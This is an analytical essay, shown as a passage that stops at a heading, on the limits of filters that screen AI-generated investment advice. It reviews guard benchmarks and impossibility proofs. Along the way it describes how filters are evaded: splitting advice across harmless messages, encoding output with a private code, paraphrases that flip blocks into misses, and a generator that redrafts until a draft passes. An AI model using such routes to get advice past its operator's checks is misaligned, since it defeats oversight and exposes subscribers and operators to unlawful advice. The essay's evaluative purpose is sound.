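*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how context affects ratings of identical answers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and personal finance. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then with a profile of a particular user. For highly vulnerable users, who might combine low income, heavy debt and isolation, the typical rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the generic rating was if anything slightly too cautious.

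The researchers warn that the exact scores depend on the rating model and its instructions, which they had not validated against human judgments on a large scale. Unsafe answers and unlicensed advice are also different categories. But the experiment shows that a rating made without context can be quite wrong for a particular user even if it is reasonable for an average one.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) offers similar evidence from real conversations in four countries. The judge gave the same conversations lower safety scores when also shown the user's accumulated health profile. The instructions for the two ratings were not identical, so the profile may not explain the whole difference. But with the profile, the judge also rated harm as more likely, more severe and less well guarded against, as one would expect if the profile mattered.

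### What adding context removes

Giving a filter more information cannot raise its lowest achievable error rate, because an operator can always set the filter to ignore the extra information. If the filter receives the whole context k along with the text x, that rate becomes the average over x and k of min(P(advice | x, k), P(not advice | x, k)).

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty in language in a similar way. They write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the words and C for the context:

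H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H measures uncertainty. The left side is the uncertainty about meaning that remains after someone has read the words. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context resolves. Their example, from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means that a co-worker should bring him one. They prove that these quantities limit how often any system, even a perfect learner with unlimited training text, can recover the intended meaning from words alone.

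Their result concerns intended meaning, which is not the same as legal status, because a publisher can intend only general commentary and still give advice in law. Their formula for a finite set of meanings also fails when there are only two, because it divides by the logarithm of the number of meanings minus one, which is then zero. The simpler error-floor formula works for a choice between advice and not advice.

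In the worked example, suppose that 2,400 of the 3,000 personal replies answer a question in the current conversation, and the system sent the other 600 unprompted after looking up account data. An exchange-level filter could catch the 2,400. If the conversation didn't help classify the other 600 or the 600 lawful alerts, the floor would fall from 3,600 errors to 1,200. The operator could reduce it further by giving the filter a record of the account data used for each message and a list of the alerts open to all subscribers. The floor would reach zero only if the law were clear about every message and the filter received every relevant fact.

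### Unclear law and facts outside the conversation

The law often gives no clear answer. NASD Regulation expressly declined to set a "bright line" for recommendations and wrote that no single factor necessarily determines whether something is one. The FCA says that letting customers sort funds by price should not generally be advice, but sorting them by the firm's own opinion of their risk probably is. It also says that advice becomes more likely as a website asks for more information and processes it in more complicated ways, but it does not specify how many questions would make the result advice.

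Suppose courts would classify 60% of 1,000 messages as advice and 40% as lawful, and nothing in the facts predicts how a court would rule on any one of them. Even a filter with complete information would be wrong about at least 400. A human compliance officer would do no better, so this part of the minimum error rate is not a software defect. The operator can avoid missing any advice by treating every doubtful message as advice, but that also blocks the lawful ones.

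Some relevant facts may also be missing from the conversation. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five personal details to the questions. One version used details that users said they would likely mention, and another used those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version fully closed the gap between the generic and the personal ratings. A filter that relies on what users choose to reveal would have the same problem.

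Under European law, according to ESMA, a firm that has collected relevant facts about a client cannot avoid making a personal recommendation by ignoring them if the client could reasonably expect the firm to take them into account. Suppose a subscriber gives her retirement date and income when she joins in January, and in June asks whether a certain fund is worth buying. If the service encourages her to think that it remembers her answers, the reply could count as based on her circumstances even if the model never received those answers.

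A client cannot always expect a firm to be using the information it holds about her. In ESMA's example, a client gave a firm personal details to get a mortgage and later uses the same firm's online service to place her own trades. She could not reasonably assume that the firm was using the mortgage details. To apply this test, a filter would need data on what information the firm holds, how the firm collected it and what the firm led the client to believe.

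### Advice spread over several harmless messages

A recommendation can build up over several messages, as with the article, alert and link about gold miners. NASD Regulation's notice describes a tool that suggests a general mix of investments, such as 60% equities, 20% bonds and 20% cash. That suggestion alone would not trigger a broker's duty to check suitability. If the tool then lists securities the customer could buy to reach that mix, the two steps together could be a recommendation. FINRA later kept this principle.

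ESMA similarly treats generic advice, such as a suggestion to prefer bonds to shares, as part of the regulated service if it leads up to a recommendation of particular funds. Under ESMA's approach, a price alert such as "This share has reached €50" is normally just information, but if the firm had earlier recommended selling at €50, the alert is part of a "multiple step recommendation process" and counts as a personal recommendation.

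Suppose the AI newsletter tells the 57-year-old subscriber in March that people ten years from retirement often hold 60% in stocks, then sends her its list of favourite stock funds in April. A filter with her full history could stop the April list because it completes the recommendation. But the operator would have to decide how far back the filter should look, and neither regulator sets a period after which earlier messages stop counting.

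A complete written history may not be enough either. In another of ESMA's examples, a firm emails research to a group of clients, and its sales staff then phone them to discuss the merits of a particular investment that the research identifies for each client. The emails and calls together amount to a personal recommendation. The filter inspects the email before the call takes place, so no record of past dealings could reveal the call.

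### Filtering by meaning and Rice's theorem

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filtering by meaning is impossible for more fundamental reasons. They distinguish syntactic rules, such as a ban on listed words, from semantic rules, such as a ban on instructions for committing crimes, and make two main arguments about semantic rules.

One argument concerns text that contains or describes a computer program. It relies on Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

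Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete a file. Take any program A that deletes nothing, and write a new program that runs A and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if A eventually finishes, so the checker could determine whether A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

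Rice's theorem is about programs, so it does not directly apply to a recommendation to buy a fund. Applying it would require showing that identifying advice is as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do, which Glukhov and colleagues do not try to do. They also concede that real systems have limited memory and output, so the theorem "does not technically apply" even to programs, although checking programs remains difficult in practice.

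Amer and colleagues state the general limit more exactly. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. If the texts have a maximum length, only finitely many can be forbidden, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though there may be no general method for constructing it.

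A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still have a low error rate, because the system might almost never produce those texts. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set of forbidden texts and any given pattern of output, some filter blocks every forbidden text and keeps the rate of wrongly blocked outputs below any chosen level above zero, such as one in a million. This filter passes a finite list of permitted texts that the system commonly produces and blocks everything else. The proof does not give a method for compiling the list. An operator also could not decide whether to list the 60/40 sentence, because it has no fixed status.

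### A recipient with a private code

Glukhov and colleagues' other argument covers texts of limited length, so it comes closer to real systems. They assume that a model can follow a user's instructions to transform its output reversibly, and that the user may be able to reverse a transformation the filter doesn't know. They also count a transformed message as forbidden if the original was forbidden and the recipient can recover it. Under these assumptions, any text could stand for a forbidden one, so the rule must forbid every text or none.

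This is an extreme version of the information problem, in which the missing context is the recipient's private code. The error floor depends on how often a text carries a forbidden message, whereas the theorem is only about whether it could. Hardly any newsletter subscribers have such a code, so there is almost no chance that an article on bond yields secretly carries personal advice.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this strict result does not cover a filter that judges requests and outputs together. They argue that users could still get around such a filter by collecting harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them. Spreading advice over several messages is similar, but their user has to know how the pieces fit together, while the 57-year-old subscriber asked for help because she did not know how to divide her savings.

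### When checking takes too much computation

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that would remain even if the filter received both the prompt and the answer, because the limit comes from the amount of computation needed to recognise the harm.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long series of calculations to solve, even with many computers working at once. Under this assumption, for any language model, it is possible to construct another that runs about as fast, along with a definition of harm under which its outputs are harmful. No efficient filter, meaning one whose computation does not grow impractically fast with the size of the problem, can distinguish the new model's outputs from the original's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

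The result shows that such a model and such a definition of harm can exist, but not that ordinary models or legal rules behave this way. Ball and colleagues call the models in a related proof about filtering prompts "contrived", but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack that stole more than $60 million from programs running on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a good reason for caution when a model might be working against its operator.

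The theorem by Ball and colleagues has much less bearing on a newsletter that answers subscribers' ordinary questions in ordinary sentences. Once a lawyer knows who received the 60/40 sentence, what she had asked and what kind of service replied, deciding whether it is advice may require difficult judgment but not an infeasible computation. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety "cannot be achieved" by filters outside the model. Their theorem supports this as a warning against universal guarantees, but it does not give the error rate of any particular filter in ordinary use.

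### Subscribers who try to get around the filter

An operator still has to consider the few subscribers who set out to get forbidden advice, because a low average error rate may hide the harm they cause. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound on the expected loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the user is trying to defeat the filter, σ is the probability that such a user succeeds, and λ is the minimum loss from each success. If one use in 1,000 is an attempt, half of the attempts succeed and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, however accurately the filter handles everyone else. These three numbers are assumptions, and an operator would have to estimate its own. A generator that redrafts blocked messages until one passes could cause similar losses even if every user acted in good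 faith.

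## How well do classifiers recognise regulated advice?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well classifiers recognise investment advice as the law defines it. Researchers have tested them on related categories, such as requests for stock tips, financial fraud and breaches of Chinese banking rules, and detection rates ranged from almost zero to more than 90%. The classifiers that scored highest were trained on examples very similar to those in the test. Most of these tests also leave out the messages that would cause the most trouble for a newsletter, which look harmless and count as advice only because of the relationship between sender and recipient.

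### Building a guard

A guard is a classifier that checks what people ask an AI system or what the system answers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, built one for finance, medicine and law in four steps:

1. They listed 13 harmful categories, including fraud, self-harm and "Unqualified Professional Advice".
2. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had language models write harmful and harmless requests about them, along with answers and refusals.
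3. Three language models from different companies independently assigned each example to a category or marked it harmless. The researchers kept an example only if at least two of the three chose the same category.
4. They added general conversations and trained a fairly small model on the resulting 56,653 examples to label text safe or unsafe.

The finished guard doesn't report a category. An operator can't tell whether it blocked a message as unqualified advice or as fraud, and can't make it stricter about advice alone.

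The rule in step 3 removed 4.8% of the specialist examples. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it excludes the messages that careful readers disagree about how to classify, and a newsletter's filter would have to process plenty of those.

Some guards, such as Google's ShieldGemma, return a score. ShieldGemma is given a text and a written policy and prompted to answer whether the text breaks the policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) explains that the program calculates the score from the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token, rather than from a written answer. If "Yes" has a probability of 30% and "No" has 20%, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the guard flags the text.

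The score measures how strongly the model favours "Yes", not how likely a court is to call the message advice. Interpreting it as that likelihood would require checking the scores against real legal judgments.

### Applying a written policy

ShieldGemma, an early example, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are judges that take the rule as input along with the text. Newer judges separate the parts of the task more clearly. Shieldstral, one of the models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, receives the full policy as its instruction, a moderation question as its query, and the post as a document. Meta's Llama Guard 4 uses its own list of harms by default, but an operator can replace the list with other categories and definitions.

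A model given a policy may not apply it. *LPG* (2026) reports that models which reason freely before answering tend to process the policy superficially and rely instead on the ideas of harm learned in safety training. This is a serious weakness for investment advice, because a polite suggestion to buy an index fund looks nothing like the violent or abusive material in ordinary safety training.

The remedy in *LPG* is to make the model follow a fixed order: identify what the user really wants, pick the relevant rules from a numbered list, check each one, and give a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3". A newsletter's list might have separate rules for recommending an investment, answering an individual's question and using a subscriber's details. The numbered verdict would at least show a compliance officer which rule the model flagged.

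### Categories that resemble the legal one

Several widely used lists of harms include a category that sounds like regulated advice. Llama Guard 3 uses the list from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, which has a "specialized advice" category that covers finance. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's AILuminate benchmark accepts specialised advice as long as the model adds a disclaimer. This may be reasonable for a general chatbot, but Westpac's callers also gave a disclaimer, and Australia's High Court still held that they had given personal advice. A guard trained on the MLCommons rule would allow the reply to the 57-year-old subscriber if it ended with a disclaimer.

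Other labels refer to the sender's status. Choi and colleagues' category concerns "unqualified" advice, and NVIDIA's taxonomy has one for "unauthorized advice". A registered adviser and an unlicensed newsletter can send the same reply, so a guard that receives only the conversation cannot check whether the sender has a licence. It can only look for text that resembles professional advice.

Gehrmann and colleagues, who mostly work at the financial data company Bloomberg, wrote a more detailed category with the help of financial specialists. They call it "Financial Services Impartiality". It covers suggestions of brokers or trading strategies, answers about whether to buy, sell or hold an investment, rankings and scores of investments, and price forecasts. One of their sample violations is "I recommend starting with a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds or ETFs." (ETFs are funds that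 trade on an exchange like shares.)

That sentence could appear in an investment newsletter. Christopher Lowe's newsletters contained specific recommendations to buy and sell, and Seeking Alpha publishes scores for thousands of securities, yet both fell within the publisher's exclusion. A guard that applied the Bloomberg category perfectly would block much of what an investment newsletter lawfully publishes. The researchers designed the category to describe risks to financial companies, not to mark the legal boundary, and they note that the risk is lower for a firm whose business is giving advice.

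### Bloomberg's test of general guards

Gehrmann and colleagues tested four guards on material from four red-teaming events, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The participants, who had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, questioned several systems that answered financial queries using news and company filings. At least three trained annotators labelled each query or answer, and the majority decided the label. The resulting dataset contained 10,400 queries, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe.

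The researchers tested each guard first with its own categories, then with the Bloomberg categories added to its prompt. They also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no guard should block. The table gives the results for the 930 queries in the impartiality category, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a large stock index fund). A query counts as caught if the guard flagged it for any reason.

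| Guard | Caught, own categories | Ordinary queries blocked, own categories | Caught, Bloomberg categories added | Ordinary queries blocked, Bloomberg categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1% | 0.0% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 32% | 0.2% | 35% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS (NVIDIA) | 5% | 0.5% | 16% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0.0% | 73% | 32.8% |

Llama Guard 3 was the only guard with a category for specialised advice, but it missed about two thirds of the queries. Adding a description of the category helped it very little. The description greatly improved ShieldGemma's detection, but ShieldGemma also blocked about a third of the ordinary business queries. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that training tied the guards to their original categories, which limited the effect of a new definition in the prompt.

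The guards did worse on answers, which are what an output filter has to judge. The best of them, ShieldGemma with the added categories, caught only a quarter of the unsafe answers across all categories, and only 18% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Those figures imply that it caught about 190 of the 772 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged close to 900 safe ones. The researchers note that the answers tended to be long and nuanced, while many queries were a single blunt question.

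All four guards date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may well do better. Because the participants were trying to cause trouble, the material contained far more violations than normal use would. The wrongful-block rates on ordinary queries don't have this second problem and are more useful to anyone running a service.

### Guards trained on financial material

Later studies usually report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of forbidden messages that the guard catches, so a recall of 80% means a miss rate of 20%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are forbidden. The formula is

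F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a guard gets a high score only if both are high.

On Choi and colleagues' financial test, their own guard scored 94.1 out of 100 for requests and 96.7 for answers. WildGuard, a well-regarded general guard, scored 84.8 and 82.4. OpenAI's moderation service, which detects content such as hate and violence, scored zero on both. These scores cover all 13 categories together, with no separate score for unqualified advice, so they don't measure how well the guards recognise advice in particular. The filtering used on the training data had also removed many of the doubtful examples from the test.

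*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples based on more than 150 policy documents. Its finance sources included FINRA's 2025 oversight report and a US Treasury review of AI. The best F1 score in finance was 90.4, from one of IBM's Granite Guardian models, while Microsoft's Azure service and a small version of ShieldGemma scored zero. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 53% of the violations. The finance rules covered fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering. A subscriber can ask where to put her savings without mentioning anything suspicious, which a person planning to launder money usually can't do.

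In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing compliance with financial regulation. They used a language model to extract prohibited conduct from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and three senior financial experts helped organise it into 35 types of violation. The researchers then generated requests and answers, trained a guard model on almost half a million of them, and set aside about a thousand pairs for experts to label. The guard received the request along with the answer it was judging.

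The guard scored 85.4 on answers, while the small model it was built from scored 22.9 before training. GPT-5.1, a far larger general model given the same instructions and list of violations, scored 64.1. Training on the particular rules mattered more than size.

The comparison still favours the trained guard. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples produced by the same process as the test examples, while GPT-5.1 was given none. GPT-5.1 is also no longer a current model. The rules cover lending fraud, foreign exchange, data security and other matters where a violation is usually at least partly visible in the text. Even on these rules, the guard did best on procedural rules with clear definitions and worst on corruption, where the researchers thought it needed to judge intent and context.

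A newsletter that used a guard with an F1 score of 85 would also miss many advice messages. If precision and recall were both 85%, the guard would miss 15 of every 100 advice messages, and about 15 of every 100 messages it blocked would be lawful.

### Adapting a guard to new rules

A newsletter operator is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples, so a guard that they could retrain from a rulebook would be valuable. Dou and colleagues tried this with ten policy documents their guard had not seen. They had the model generate its own practice questions from the documents and train itself to classify them, without human labels. Its F1 score rose from 68.4 to 93.6.

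The test consisted of 100 expert-written queries, all violations. With no lawful queries in the set, the guard couldn't block one by mistake, so its precision was automatically 100%. Working backwards through the formula shows that it caught 52 of the 100 violations before the extra training and 88 afterwards. Recall did improve, but a guard that flagged every query would have scored 100, and the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the guard becoming more likely to flag any query, lawful or not.

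An operator who tried this with the rules on investment advice would therefore also need a set of lawful messages, ideally ones that are hard to tell from the unlawful ones. Seeking Alpha's alerts about "your portfolio" would be good examples to start with.

### Advice that emerges over a conversation

In *Between the Lines*, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the newsletter's problem. They work at the asset manager BlackRock and wanted to know whether a language model can recognise investment advice spread over several turns. They had OpenAI models write conversations of five or ten turns between a customer and an assistant. In some, the assistant moves step by step from general information to an obvious recommendation. In others, no single answer is advice, but the answers together are meant to imply a recommendation.

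The judge received the whole conversation and classified it as containing advice or not. It was given either instructions alone or instructions with six labelled conversations as examples, chosen at random or for their similarity to the one under review. The table gives the judge's recall.

| What the judge received | Escalating, 5 turns | Escalating, 10 turns | Spread out, 5 turns | Spread out, 10 turns |
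|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Six random examples | 95% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| Six similar examples | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

Without examples, the judge missed more than half of the advice that was spread across long conversations. Well-chosen examples roughly doubled its recall on those conversations with almost no downside, which is a good reason for operators using a policy judge to include some.

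The judge also often assigned high confidence to its wrong answers about the spread-out conversations. Many companies plan to have the software handle clear cases and send uncertain ones to a person, but many of these mistakes would never reach that person because the judge would not mark them as uncertain.

I am cautious about the recall figures, however, because a language model also supplied the labels treated as correct. Li and colleagues print one of the spread-out conversations, in which a customer asks about the risks of high-yield bonds, the effect of volatile markets, the meaning of yield and ways to diversify. She reveals nothing about herself, and the assistant names no particular bond. A European lawyer would probably call this general information, and a judge that passed it would arguably be right. Some of the supposed misses may therefore result from questionable labels.

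Li and colleagues give no wrongful-block rates either. They report recall because missed advice is worse for a regulated firm than a false alarm, but they acknowledge that both would matter in a working system. They also warn that their categories are not a legal definition. The OpenAI models they used to write the conversations date from 2024 and 2025, although the paper appeared in November 2026.

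### How far do experts agree?

Testing how well a classifier recognises regulated advice requires people who can identify such advice. There appears to be no public dataset of messages labelled for this by lawyers or compliance staff, and so no figure for how often they would agree with each other. The available figures come from related tasks.

Dou and colleagues' three experts independently labelled 1,050 pairs of requests and answers and agreed 86.9% of the time. After discussion, they changed 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs on which they still couldn't agree.

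Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. If both call 90% of messages lawful at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often use a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

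If the 86.9% is the agreement between pairs of experts choosing between safe and unsafe, the mix of labels in the final dataset implies a kappa a little under 0.7. That is respectable, but it would mean that even specialists following written guidelines disagreed fairly often.

*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, reports much higher agreement on one question and ordinary agreement on another. Two human annotators scored the same conversations for compliance and for personalisation, meaning how far the advice changed with the client's circumstances. Their kappa was 0.98 for compliance but only 0.74 for personalisation. (The study used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

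The personalisation score is much closer to the legal question about a newsletter. The lowest grade covers "generic boilerplate that would fit any user", a middle grade covers a template with the client's numbers filled in, and the top grade requires clear evidence that several facts about the client changed the advice. Courts and regulators consider similar things when deciding whether a message is tailored. If trained annotators using a rubric disagree fairly often, they would probably disagree at least as often if they had only the Investment Advisers Act and *Lowe* to guide them.

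Choi and colleagues report kappas of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers. These measure agreement between the language models' labels and those of several of the researchers, who had worked in banking and who audited and corrected the models' labels. People who start from a proposed answer tend to accept it, so this method usually produces higher agreement than labelling from scratch. It also can't show whether two bankers would have agreed with each other.

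If two qualified people disagree about one message in eight, a guard whose labels differ from one person's at about the same rate may be doing as well as the other person. The operator could check this by having several securities lawyers label the newsletter's own messages, with the full context, before anyone discusses them. It should keep the messages on which the lawyers disagree as a separate group. Discarding them, as most of these studies did, would make the guard's score look better and hide how the guard handles borderline messages, which is what the operator most needs to know.

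### Does the verdict change when the wording does?

A guard may also give different verdicts on sentences that mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a guard that scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98, where 1 is completely safe, but scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, which classed it as unsafe.

To measure the problem, the researchers had a small language model respond to prompts from a dataset on hateful language. The same model then rephrased each response several times and, in a separate step, removed versions whose meaning had changed. Six guards scored every version. The researchers counted a flip if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of the 0.5 threshold from the original.

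For every guard, less than 1% of the responses first rated confidently safe flipped. Depending on the guard, 24% to 83% of those in the uncertain middle flipped, as did 36% to 75% of those first rated confidently unsafe. The last result is the most worrying for a filter, because those flips turn correct blocks into misses.

The true problem may be smaller than reported. A set of paraphrases counts as flipped if even one of them flips, so if each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping, about 40% of sets would count. Some of the percentages for confidently unsafe responses are suspiciously round, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests they rest on few cases.

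The paraphrases were also imperfect. When Pinneri and Louizos tested their checking model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the standard they had set. They could raise this share by accepting only the model's most confident answers. But one of their published examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access". These are different instructions, so it may be correct for a guard to score them differently.

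### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every version of a response about the same score. For each set of paraphrases they chose a target score t and adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = average of |pᵢ − t|

where pᵢ is the safety score of paraphrase i. The training needs no human labels, because the target comes from the guard's own scores.

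Using the mean score as the target produced very few flips, but it tended to push all the scores towards safe and made the guards less accurate. Consistency isn't enough, because a useless guard that calls everything safe would be consistent too. The researchers instead based the target on how the scores in each set were spread. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, they set a low target, near the main group. If a few scored much less safe, they set a higher one. If the scores were roughly symmetrical, they aimed slightly below the middle.

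This method cut the average flip rate by between 45% and 81%, depending on the guard. For example, the rate fell from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian model and from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard 3. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose slightly for five of the six guards and barely changed for the sixth.

The improvement was weaker when the researchers rewrote responses in styles not included in the guards' training, such as legal jargon, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. For every guard, more than half of the uncertain responses still flipped. For two of the larger models, flips among the confidently safe responses became more common. All six guards are older than the current generation, and hateful language is a different subject from investing, so the exact rates won't apply to a newsletter.

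### Paraphrases of advice

The method would need changes before anyone used it on advice. A paraphrase of a hateful remark is normally still hateful, but a paraphrase of a personal recommendation may no longer be one. The European test depends on whether the sender presents an investment as suitable for the recipient, so "this fund is right for you" can be a personal recommendation when "this fund is a good one" is not. Many people would accept the second as a loose paraphrase of the first, but training a guard to score them the same would teach it to ignore a legal difference.

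The opposite kind of example, with different wording but the same legal status, would be more useful. The three replies that avoided the banned words all recommend the same portfolio to the subscriber with $200,000 in cash, so a reliable filter should treat them alike. An operator could build sets like this for common questions, ask a lawyer to confirm that every version has the same legal status in its context, and measure how often the filter's result changes between versions.

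The filter would have to receive the question too, or the test would penalise it for lacking information it was never given. Recent guards often judge an answer together with the request that led to it, and this design is becoming more common.

### Rewording the legal question

A policy judge's verdicts can also vary with how the operator words the rule. The same model may judge the same reply differently when asked "Does this reply make a personal recommendation?" than when asked "Is the reply based on the recipient's circumstances?" Even if a lawyer approved both questions as statements of the same rule, the operator would not know in advance which one the model would answer more accurately.

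Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) offer a way to test this in *Say It Another Way*. They argue that an auditor learns little from free rewriting because it changes too many things at once, so they make one kind of change at a time, such as replacing words with synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, or making the style more formal. They keep a paraphrase only if it follows the instruction, preserves the meaning and sounds like something a real user might write.

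People checked 4,452 of these paraphrases, and the researchers used the results to test an automatic filter for bad ones. The filter worked well for changes to a more formal style (F1 score of 91) but poorly for changes of voice (54), which the human annotators also disagreed about more often. Automatic checks would be even less dependable for a legal rule, where replacing "suitable for" with "of interest to" looks like swapping in a harmless synonym but changes the legal test.

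The researchers audited nine language models with the approved paraphrases, and the effects varied with the kind of change. Their questions concerned social bias and general knowledge, so the results don't show whether models answer questions of legal interpretation consistently. Pinneri and Louizos didn't test that either, because they reworded the response but not the guard's instructions.

An operator could test this by writing perhaps twenty versions of the policy question that its lawyers accept as equivalent, then running each on the same few hundred conversations. If the judge blocks the reply about the subscriber's savings under twelve versions and passes it under eight, the miss rate measured with any one version depends partly on an arbitrary choice of words. Taking a majority vote across all twenty would make the verdict steadier but require twenty times as many runs, and the majority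 could still be wrong about the law.

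## What changes when the generator works on its own and can retry?

When a generator works on its own, the operator can no longer use a filter's miss rate to predict how much advice will reach subscribers. Tests measure how the filter judges a single draft, but an autonomous generator may write a million and try again whenever the filter blocks one. Even if the filter catches 90% of advice, unlimited redrafting can send advice to about two-thirds of the subscribers who ask for it. The system may also make decisions the filter never inspects, such as when to publish and whose messages to answer.

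### A small error rate at high volume

Suppose 5% of a newsletter's drafts are advice, and the filter catches 90% of the advice and wrongly blocks 2% of the lawful text. These assumed rates are fairly generous given how classifiers have done in tests. Out of a million drafts, the filter passes 5,000 of the 50,000 that are advice and 931,000 of the 950,000 that are lawful. About 0.53% of the 936,000 published items are therefore advice.

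A human writer with the same error rate who answered ten subscribers a week would send about three such messages a year. The SEC's 1987 release makes some allowance for rare and isolated advice, which might cover the three messages but could hardly cover 5,300.

Spot checks are also less informative than they seem. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen published items has a 59% chance of finding no advice, and would have to read about 190 on average to find one example.

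The 0.53% also depends on what subscribers write. If they start asking more personal questions, so that 20% of drafts are advice, about 2.5% of published items will be advice, nearly five times as many as before. An operator therefore can't assume that an error rate measured in January still holds in June, even if nobody has changed the filter.

### Redrafting until something passes

These figures assume that the system drops a draft when the filter blocks it. However, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) explains that generating several candidates and submitting one that a checker accepts is a standard way to make language models more accurate. This works well when the checker is reliable, but if it sometimes accepts bad answers, every extra attempt is another chance for one to get through.

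Take a request like the one from the 57-year-old subscriber with all her savings in cash. Suppose 95% of the system's drafts are advice, because advice is what she asked for. The filter is the same as before, and each draft is independent of the others. Each draft then has one of three results:

- It is advice and passes: 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095
- It is lawful and passes: 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049
- The filter blocks it: 1 − 0.095 − 0.049 = 0.856

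With one try, advice goes out on 9.5% of such requests. The system retries only if the filter blocks the previous draft, so a second try adds 0.856 × 0.095, or 8.1 percentage points, and a third adds 0.856 × 0.856 × 0.095, or 7.0 points. The total for three tries is about 25%.

If the system redrafts until something passes, it will eventually send a reply. Each draft has a 0.095 chance of being advice that passes and a 0.049 chance of being a reply that passes and isn't advice, so the system sends advice on 0.095 / 0.144, or 66%, of requests. It needs about seven drafts per request on average.

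Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer. The same algebra works for wrongly accepted ones:

P(advice after N tries) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that a draft is advice and passes (0.095), and s is the probability that a draft passes at all (0.144). The first factor, 66%, does not depend on N, so redrafting raises the number of replies without changing the share that are advice. With a single try, two-thirds of the replies that reach these subscribers are advice, but only 14% of the subscribers get a reply.

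Unlimited redrafting weakens even a much better filter. If the filter caught 99% of advice, the system would send advice on about 1% of these requests with a single try, but on 16% with unlimited redrafting. Making the filter stricter about lawful text makes things worse. If the original filter blocked half of the lawful drafts, including polite refusals to answer, the figure for unlimited redrafting would rise from 66% to 79%, because each blocked refusal gives the system another chance to write advice that passes.

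### The jobs that need several tries

Most of a newsletter's jobs are unlike this request, but requests like it return to the filter repeatedly. Suppose the system has a million jobs, of which 950,000 are articles that never contain advice and 50,000 are requests like the one above. The table shows the first three tries.

| Try | Jobs still waiting | Items released | Advice among them | Share that is advice |
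|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | 938,200 | 4,750 | 0.5% |
| Second | 61,800 | 24,783 | 4,066 | 16% |
| Third | 37,017 | 5,648 | 3,480 | 62% |

Nearly all the articles pass on the first or second try. By the third try, 99% of the jobs still waiting are personal requests, and an item that passes is probably advice. With no limit on tries, the system would send about 33,000 advice messages instead of 4,750.

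*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same effect in programming, where programs were accepted if they passed automated tests. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

### When one miss leads to another

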